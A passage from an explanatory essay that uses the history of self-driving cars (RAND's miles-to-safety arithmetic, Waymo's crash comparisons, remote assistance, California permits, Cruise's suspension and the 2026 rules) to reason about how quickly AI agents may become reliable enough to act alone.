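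Ten doublings may also improve reliability less for an agent than for a car. If a system now completes a task half the time and failures come at a constant rate, as METR assumed for driving, ten doublings cut failures on that task to about 1 in 1,500. For software, METR fits a different curve, in which each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. If that curve holds for ten doublings, the agent would still fail about 1 time in 400.

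### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Crashes are a more direct measure of safety than disengagements, but serious ones are rare. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would give a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

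e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If cars drive n miles without an event, we can be 95 percent confident that the event rate is at most 3/n per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to the death rate for American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, compared with the 55 Google had at the time, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, running day and night at 25 miles per hour.

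Safety is easiest to demonstrate when a company's cars have had no fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate to within 20 percent, a company would have to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
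| The cars' own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below human drivers', with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them, and would also need simulation, other kinds of testing and pilot programs. Waymo opened to the public after driving far fewer than 275 million miles. Two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers, published in 2024, covered 3.8 million and 7.1 million miles.

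Estimates of how many years it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe were too pessimistic because they assumed the fleet would not grow. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has studied automated vehicle safety for decades, estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 rides a week. It now gives ten times as many, and by the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum.

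But RAND's minimum applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in two fatal crashes. If both deaths count as failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 6.3/n, and Waymo would need about 580 million miles to show its death rate is no higher than the human rate RAND used. Waymo has much stronger evidence on injuries, which are far more common.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless miles and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures below run through June 2026 and cover surface streets only.

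| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot by neighborhood. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that federal researchers think go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 percent to 74 percent. The airbag figures are not corrected for unreported crashes.

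Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the kind of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where humans would have had 169. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) collected objections from several researchers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied to them the same month. Henry Liu, who leads a transportation research center at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and lacked the raw data. Anyone can download the crash list and the mileage, as The Argument pointed out, but until then mostly Waymo's own researchers had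 analyzed them.

In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, followed with an outside analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It removed duplicates and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were down by 81 percent, almost the same as in Waymo's analysis. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few miles, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human one.

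The institute couldn't do the same for other companies. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided this problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. Disproportionately few of the driverless cars' crashes happened while turning across traffic or involved no other vehicle. Driverless cars rear-ended others about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang also found that companies fill in the federal crash reports differently. For cars with nobody aboard, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, but Cruise entered a remote driver. A researcher who selects only "none" therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

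### What the critics say about the comparison

Liu thought it unfair to compare cars that mostly drive on slow city streets with human driving in general. Waymo avoids that comparison by leaving freeways out of its human figures, but its analysis therefore doesn't cover freeway driving. The incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways in November caused no collisions, according to Sataua, so even a perfect crash count would not have given warning.

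A better objection is that robotaxis often have nobody inside to get hurt, since nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven empty. Koopman calculates that a robotaxi averages half an occupant, against one and a half for an ordinary taxi, including its driver, so it should cause a third as much harm to its occupants even if it crashes as often. In the sample Jang studied, someone was hurt in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of crashes involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with someone aboard raises the driverless figure to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the gap.

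That adjustment is rough, because cars with passengers travel at different times and on different routes from empty ones. It also concerns the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off airbags are down by as much as injuries. Empty cars therefore make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't account for most of its advantage.

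Liu, Koopman and MIT's Bryan Reimer object that the software keeps changing, so miles driven on old versions may be a poor guide to the current one. Koopman would "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo answers that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a technology, and that it checks each release before using it. Pooling seems to have hidden an improvement in Waymo's own record. An older example on its website gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The total is now 79 in 271.3 million, so there were 45 in the later 200 million miles, less than half the earlier rate. New cities and changes in method may explain part of that drop. But a bad update is still possible, as Koopman warns, so how well the record of past versions predicts the next one's safety depends on the company's checks.

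The sharpest dispute was over deaths. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two fatal crashes and got a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument objected that Zipper, who reported the calculation, had mixed two units. If two cars collide and one person dies, both cars are counted as involved in a fatal crash, but the national total rises by only one death. Human drivers average about 56 million miles per involvement in a fatal crash, slightly worse than Waymo's 63.5 million. Koopman divides each death among all the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths. In one of the two crashes, a speeding driver hit a line of cars stopped at a light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a different car then hit him.

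Both sides agree that two crashes are too few to support any conclusion. Koopman thinks reaching one will take about two billion miles of driving. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Professional drivers may well be safer than average, and Waymo says it lacks public data to make that comparison across its cities. But Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, notes that the collision at the light, in which the Waymo was stationary and empty, makes up a third of the statistical case. That implies about three crashes, so few that chance alone would allow a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3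 to 4.4.

### How much do distant staff help?

All these comparisons credit the car with whatever its remote staff contribute. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argues that a company can't claim its car is safe without describing the "human babysitting" behind it. Zipper writes that remote workers occasionally take the controls. Waymo denies this. It told Senator Ed Markey that remote staff had never moved its robotaxis in US on-road operations, though they could move a stopped car in rare circumstances, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The car can reject suggestions from remote staff.

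Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. With one assistant for every 43 cars, each car could get at most 1.4 minutes of attention an hour if the whole fleet were on the road. The assistants therefore can't be driving the cars, but they could be helping each one several times an hour or only once a week.

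Nobody outside the companies knows which. Senator Markey's office asked seven operators how often remote staff intervene, and all refused to say. Waymo points to an outside audit that found its program met industry standards, but meeting standards for how staff give help doesn't show how often cars need it.

Remote assistance matters less for the crash statistics than for predicting growth. The statistics count injuries regardless of who advised the car, and passengers will always ride with assistants available to help. But one assistant can cover 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times, and in the San Francisco power cut they needed it at the same time. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

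### Which measure would have forecast the date?

Waymo opened its public driverless service in 2020. A forecaster at the start of that year, with the disengagement figures for 2017 to 2019, might have waited for Waymo to go 500,000 miles between disengagements, because Templeton roughly estimates that human drivers go that far between crashes serious enough for a police report. Getting there from 13,219 miles takes 5.2 doublings, so at 0.62 doublings a year the forecast would have been 2028, about eight years too late. Waiting for RAND's 275 million miles would have put the date in the summer of 2026.

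The disengagement forecast fails because most disengagements would not have become crashes. The relevant figure was how often a safety driver had prevented a crash. Waymo could estimate this from its simulations but hadn't published the result for a long time. Templeton guessed in February 2019 that it was already very good near Phoenix. The best public clue was that Waymo had been running some cars without safety drivers since 2017, because a company that does this has seen the private data and will bear the consequences of its mistakes. The clue was still fallible, since Cruise also removed its safety drivers.

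Crash studies require millions of driverless miles, so they came too late to help forecast the opening of driverless service. They are more useful for judging whether an existing service can expand.

Few other fields publish data this good. Aviation comes closest, with public investigations and accident rates per flight or per hour flown. It also sets a much harder test. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without such a failure. American regulators collect reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, but usually not how often people used the devices, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Trading firms log every order and loss, but mostly show those logs only to regulators. Armed forces keep much of their test data secret. Forecasters in medicine, finance or defense will therefore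 often have to guess at a number the developer already has, as Templeton did in 2019.

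## Permits: did the law hold driverless cars back?

California did not allow cars to drive on public roads with an empty driver's seat until April 2018, though Waymo had been running them that way near Phoenix since 2017. Critics of regulation can cite that gap, and the permits California has required since, as a reason driverless cars came late. If they are right, AI systems should start acting alone much sooner in fields where the law is looser.

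The dates of applications, approvals and launches suggest that the law held driverless taxis back only modestly. Permits probably delayed them by one or two years in San Francisco. But permits can't explain much of the thirteen years the taxis took to reach the public in Phoenix, where the state required almost nothing. The law was a bigger obstacle for driverless trucks, which California banned outright until 2026.

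### California's permits

In 2012 California passed a law that let companies test automated cars with a driver aboard and told the DMV to write the detailed rules. The rules for testing with a safety driver took effect on September 16, 2014, and those for driverless testing and deployment (offering the cars to the public) took effect on April 2, 2018, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*. Lawyers call this kind of system prior approval, because a company may not operate until an authority permits it.

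A driverless taxi company needs approval from two California agencies. The DMV decides whether the car may be on the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. Companies in the CPUC's driverless pilot program may give the public free rides, but only a deployment permit lets them collect fares. Waymo reached the free stage in San Francisco in November 2022 (Roth, 2022).

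Each permit also specifies an operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive themselves. According to the California DMV's list for November 2026, WeRide may test driverless cars in San Jose and Santa Clara, but only in daytime. Nuro may deploy its cars in two counties at up to 35 miles per hour. Mercedes-Benz may deploy a Level 3 system, which still needs a human driver, on certain highways in daytime at up to 40 miles per hour.

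No company in California held a driverless testing permit on July 1, 2018, three months after the rules took effect. In April, forecasters in a tournament run by Kapoor and colleagues had given about a 70 percent chance that one to three companies would have one by then. Waymo received the first that autumn (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*). Dozens of companies were testing cars in the state, but the DMV had only two applications to review, so slow officials could have delayed at most two of them. The other companies had a legal route to driverless testing and weren't yet trying to use it.

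The CPUC's log of applications shows how long companies waited for the second agency. The source for the last approval is the letter granting it (CPUC, 2026).

| Request | Filed | Approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first driverless fares | November 5, 2021 | June 2, 2022 | 209 days |
| Waymo, first driverless fares | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 days |
| Cruise, expansion | December 16, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 237 days |
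| Waymo, expansion | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 days |
| Waymo, expansion | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 days |
| Waymo, expansion and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 days |

Some of the long reviews had specific causes. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. In 2026 Waymo had to add information on how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders when service breaks down. The approval then allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties, according to Electrek (2026).

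Waymo waited eight months for permission to charge for driverless rides. If it was one of the two applicants for a driverless testing permit in the spring of 2018, it had also waited about six months for that permit. Together those reviews took about 14 months, not counting the DMV's review of its deployment permit. But four years passed between Waymo getting its driverless testing permit and applying to charge. It couldn't have applied during the first two of those years, because the CPUC didn't create a procedure for driverless fares until November 2020. The procedure existed for the other two years, and Cruise used it a year before Waymo did.

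### Arizona and Texas asked for far less

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies in 2015 to support the testing of self-driving cars. In March 2018 a second order set conditions for cars with nobody aboard. A company had to state in writing that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, would obey traffic law, and could bring itself to a safe stop if the system failed. Officials did not check these statements before the cars went out. Waymo needed only the ordinary ride-hailing permit to charge passengers.

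Google's car carried a blind passenger through Austin in 2015, before Texas had any statute on driverless cars. A 2017 state law allowed cars to drive without a human if they were insured, could obey traffic law, met federal standards and carried a data recorder. It also stopped cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law also requires state authorization, which companies get mainly by certifying that they meet a list of conditions.

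| State | Driverless cars allowed | Waymo opens a public driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No ban; written statement required from March 2018 | October 2020, Phoenix area |
| California | Testing and deployment from April 2018; fares from November 2020 | August 2023, San Francisco (everyone from June 2024) |
| Texas | Statute in force from September 2017 | March 2025, Austin |

Driverless services opened in California before Texas, even though Texas had looser rules, which suggests that the law wasn't the main obstacle. Waymo opened in Texas more than a year and a half after it opened in California. Cruise was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco by mid-2022 but didn't begin service in Austin and Phoenix until the end of that year. In Arizona, where no official stood in the way, Waymo judged that it shouldn't move faster and took three years to go from its first cars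 without safety drivers to a service open to the public.

The order of launches doesn't isolate the effect of the law, because companies had other reasons for choosing where to start. Both companies had their engineers in the San Francisco area and wanted its large taxi market, which could outweigh the trouble of getting permits. Phoenix's wide streets and dry weather were good reasons for Waymo to start there, but it may also have picked the city partly because of its government. If so, the law affected where driverless taxis started much more than when. American states set their own rules, so a company that found one state too strict could begin in another. Companies don't have that option where a single national regulator decides.

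The law did hold back driverless trucks in California, where the 2018 rules excluded vehicles above 10,000 pounds. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, although within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. California's rules would have barred the same service however reliable the trucks were. The state accepted its first applications for heavy trucks a year after Aurora's launch, and it requires so many test miles that a driverless freight service there will take longer still.

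### Federal standards and Tesla's route

The federal government regulates how cars are built and leaves licensing and traffic law to the states. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, without needing advance approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if the cars are defective. Officials wrote many of the standards for cars with a human behind a steering wheel. A company that adds sensors and software to an ordinary car, as Waymo did, can keep the wheel and comply.

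Companies have needed an exemption from federal standards to remove the steering wheel and pedals from a car. In 2017 each manufacturer could get one for at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The House of Representatives was considering a bill to raise the limit to 100,000, and the tournament's forecasters correctly predicted that it would not become law that year. The limit mattered most to companies that had designed vehicles without these controls. General Motors shelved one such vehicle, the Cruise Origin, in July 2024 and blamed regulatory uncertainty. Waymo reached a fleet of about 3,000 cars without needing an exemption, so federal standards probably affected the design of driverless taxis more than when they arrived.

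Tesla has taken a different approach under the same laws. It has held a California permit to test with a safety driver since 2014, according to the DMV statement in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, but that permit doesn't allow fares. In October 2026, it was still Tesla's only automated-vehicle permit from the DMV. The company charges for rides in the San Francisco area under a charter-party carrier permit, the kind limousine firms hold. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), this permit is a prerequisite for the CPUC's driverless program but doesn't by itself authorize automated rides.

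Tesla can call its California service "Robotaxi" because an employee sits in the driver's seat and is legally driving. In March 2026 Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". Electrek (2026) pointed out that Tesla is therefore exempt from reporting trips, miles and stoppages as Waymo and Zoox must. In Austin, where Tesla didn't need permits like California's, it began in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat and started removing the employees from some cars in January 2026.

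Tesla is the best example of a company that has gone further where the law is looser. In August 2026 it was preparing to put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on public roads in Austin, with employees as the first riders, according to CBT News. It is harder to tell whether California's law is the reason Tesla keeps a human in its cars in that state. The company would have to disclose far more about its system to get a driverless permit there, and it may be unwilling to do that or unable to make a convincing case.

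### Britain, Germany and China

German companies had a legal route to putting Level 4 vehicles on the road before they had a system ready to use it. Germany passed a national law for these vehicles in 2021, ahead of almost every other country. The law requires approval of both the vehicle and the area where it will operate, and a human "technical supervisor" who can intervene remotely. Four years after the law passed, Volkswagen was still testing its robotaxis in Hamburg with safety drivers.

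In Britain, the law may turn out to delay driverless cars. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the Act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government said the full system would be in place in the second half of 2027. It planned to let companies run small passenger pilots without safety drivers from spring 2026. Waymo, which already had a service working elsewhere, announced in October 2025 that it would come to London. A legal timetable can delay such a company in a way that it could not delay German companies in 2021.

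Driverless taxi services in Chinese cities grew under local permits, usually one district at a time, without a national law designed for such cars. Baidu began charging for rides with no staff aboard about two years after Waymo opened in Phoenix. The two companies worked under very different governments and on very different streets, so the short gap is some evidence that the technology limited both of them, although money and competition between the two countries could also explain the similar timing.

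### How Cruise lost its permits

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run its paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The city asked the commission to put the approval on hold.

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could respond to a company's failures only by suspending or revoking its permit. It considered both steps too drastic, so it negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

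On October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then started a pullover maneuver, and the car dragged her 20 feet.

Cruise officials met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not told the regulators what they were missing. The firm blamed bad judgment and hostility toward regulators, and found no plan to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

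The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and declared its vehicles "not safe for public operation" (Hawkins 2023: *California DMV suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit ‘effective immediately’*). It also accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permits too. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every state, including those where nobody had ordered it to. It never got its California driverless permits back. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, but by the end of 2024 it had announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It kept the technology for driver assistance in its own cars.

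The dragging and the misleading account of it happened together, so nobody can say for certain which of them made Cruise lose its permits. A partial comparison is Pony.ai, whose driverless test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign in California in October 2021 after a rounding error made its software shut down. The DMV withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA recognized that Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately, and the DMV let it resume testing, with safety drivers, by late 2022. The crash injured nobody, so it was much easier to forgive. But a regulator that depends on a company's data has to be able to trust it, and it is hard to see how Cruise could have regained its permits while the DMV thought the company had hidden the worst part of a crash.

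General Motors also had commercial reasons to leave. It said that building a taxi business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. The loss of permits had added to these problems by stopping Cruise's driverless service while Waymo's kept growing. Waymo suffered little from Cruise's suspension. The CPUC approved Waymo's next expansion about four months later, on March 1, 2024, after the shortest review in the table above.

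### The rules of April 2026

California replaced its 2018 rules on April 28, 2026. The new rules end disengagement reports and require companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, or 100,000 and 1,000,000 in total. The law firm Covington notes that truck companies may drive up to 800,000 of their million miles outside the state.

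These distances are short for a taxi company. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would complete a phase in 25 days. The distances are also too short to show much about safety. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the injury crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The mileage minimum can keep out a company with almost no experience, but it can't distinguish a safe system from one several times worse than a human driver.

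A company must prove that its system is safe mainly through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists 14 subjects that a safety case must cover, including cybersecurity, maintenance, testing, and what the company does after a crash. For driverless cars, the safety case must describe when remote assistants step in, what they can see, and the average and longest delays in communication with the car. It must also give examples of safety incidents the company detected and explain how the company dealt with them.

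Federal regulators had for years invited companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, but Covington says companies tended to submit general descriptions. The California DMV will evaluate each safety case and may bring in outside experts. It must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" before it allows deployment, but the rules don't define the term, so two officials could read the same evidence and reach different decisions. A company also has to get its permit modified before it makes changes such as operating on new days or using a different level of automation, and the modification can require more test miles and documents.

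The new rules also changed enforcement. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area, hours, speed, road types or weather, or require a person in the car. It can also act against a company that fails to answer a request for information. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The California State Assembly notes that these notices carry no set penalty.

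The Teamsters union has promised to challenge the rules in court. Covington adds that some design requirements, such as a light inside the car showing that the software is driving, may intrude on matters reserved for the federal government. Opponents could therefore still weaken the system through a union lawsuit or a claim of federal authority.

Strict rules might even help the industry by making people more willing to accept its cars. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 81 percent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements, though, and people who say a rule would reassure them may still not ride in a driverless car.

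### The freeway ban

The DMV soon used its new powers against Waymo, the largest operator. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, several of its cars drove into construction zones. The company stopped freeway rides nationwide, recalled nearly 4,000 cars to change their software, and resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

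On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state, for testing or public service. The DMV said it acted because the cars kept entering work zones despite the corrections made after May. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard", which under the new rules means that severe injury is substantially likely unless the state acts before it can finish investigating. No crash had occurred, and the rules didn't require the DMV to wait for one.

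Waymo's taxis kept running on city streets. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only have suspended the company's whole driverless service in California, left it alone, or negotiated a voluntary cut, as it had with Cruise. A regulator can use a smaller penalty earlier and more often, so companies may face more interruptions under the new rules, but each should hurt their business less than a full suspension.

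On the day of the ban, Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although no authority there had required it to. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To return to California's freeways without them, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can recognize and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The state has set no date for a decision. Freeway rides were available in California for about ten of the first twelve months after Waymo opened them to passengers.

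## The argument that AI agents will follow the same path

Permits explain only a small part of the wait for driverless taxis. Companies spent much of the rest making the cars reliable, and some people expect AI agents to need the same slow work. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, bases this view on his experience as an engineer, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (not the Kapoor who ran the forecasting tournament) base it on how new technologies spread.

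### The march of nines

In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close to ready. The public couldn't take such rides for another six years, and then only around Phoenix.

Karpathy used self-driving cars as an example in a January 2024 essay and again in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He describes the work of making a system reliable as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, a system that works 99 percent of the time has two, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Karpathy thinks every nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration needs only the first nine, so a system can look nearly finished when most of the work is still to come.

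In five years at Tesla, Karpathy's team added two or three nines (he isn't sure which), or one every 20 to 30 months. METR's estimate for Tesla's software, one doubling every 20 months, implies a slower pace of about five and a half years per nine, because each nine is a tenfold improvement, or 3.3 doublings. Both figures are rough, since Karpathy was speaking from memory and METR relied on drivers' reports. The four nines between 90 percent and 99.999 percent would take about seven years at Karpathy's fastest pace and 22 at METR's.

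Karpathy expects a long gap between demonstration and product only where failures have serious consequences. That excludes much casual programming but includes software that a business depends on, where he says one mistake could expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that a coding agent works so fast that an error a human would make once in seven years could turn up far sooner.

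Karpathy told Patel that it would take about a decade to build agents that an employer could use like an employee or an intern. He said that agents at the time weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. When Patel asked why it would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy cited intuition from about 15 years in the field: "it just feels like a decade to me." The march of nines is a reason to expect a long wait, but he didn't use it to calculate the ten-year estimate.

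### How small errors compound

Agents need high reliability partly because their tasks take many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

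An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right will therefore fail most hundred-step tasks. It would have to get 99.9 percent right to do equally well on thousand-step tasks.

The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes along the way. If the agent finds and repairs a share c of its errors before they do harm, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 99 percent and c at 90 percent, that chance is 0.1 percent, the same as if p were 99.9 percent and the agent corrected nothing. The chance of finishing a hundred steps then rises from 37 percent to 90 percent.

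Real agents don't fit the formula well even without that correction. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If its failures occurred at random at a constant rate, it would have succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 44 minutes. Its actual 80 percent time horizon was 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR found that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

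So an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, and retrying helps little with tasks it always fails. It is hard to know in advance which tasks an agent will always complete, but a company that can tell can hand those over now and keep the others, much as Waymo started on the wide, dry streets of suburban Phoenix.

### Learning from real use

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better driving software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which improved the software. This process took AlphaZero a few hours but took the cars more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference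 to safety, which limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. It also had a perfect simulator, because a program that follows the rules of chess reproduces the game exactly, while a simulated street leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. The comparison therefore combines two differences, the harm errors cause and the quality of the simulation. In other fields, one difference can exist without the other. A trading program, for example, can practice on years of recorded prices without losing money, but the recordings don't show how other traders would have reacted to its orders.

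Narayanan and Kapoor think agents that book travel or handle customer service face a milder version of the problem, since their mistakes do less harm than a crash but still too much to let them learn freely on real customers. They also expect many separate loops, because much of what an organization knows isn't written down, and companies and hospitals are reluctant to share private data. An agent may therefore have to learn the work again in each industry or even each firm.

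Even after a product works, people have to change how they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factories saw little gain from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. They also cite an August 2024 survey that found 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. They conclude that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

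This argument is broader than Karpathy's and harder to refute. A system that gained several nines of reliability in a year would prove Karpathy's rule wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect decades to pass before most organizations used it.

### Why driving may be a poor guide

Paul Christiano lost a dozen bets on self-driving cars, but he thinks concluding that reliability holds everything back would read too much into one example. Most driving is easy, and the job is largely to avoid mistakes in the rare moments that are hard. Drivers make a long series of quick decisions that they can't take back, while software engineers can think for an hour, run tests and start again. In many jobs, Christiano argues, the exceptional moments matter because they are chances to do something valuable, and missing one does much less harm than a crash.

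In the formula above, Christiano's view is that c is close to zero for a driver and can be high for an engineer. This fits software well, but it depends on finding the error before it does harm. For an agent that deletes a customer database or sends money to the wrong account, c is close to zero, as it is for a driver. Karpathy's example of leaked Social Security numbers is also an error that no one can undo. Much office work includes both reversible and irreversible steps, so a company could let an agent draft freely and require a person's approval before anything irreversible.

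Christiano also questions the assumption that driving is easy for a machine because most people can do it. Evolution made humans very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving could be harder to automate than engineering or science. Events in 2026 support him. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Two months later, Waymo's cars were still driving into closed construction zones.

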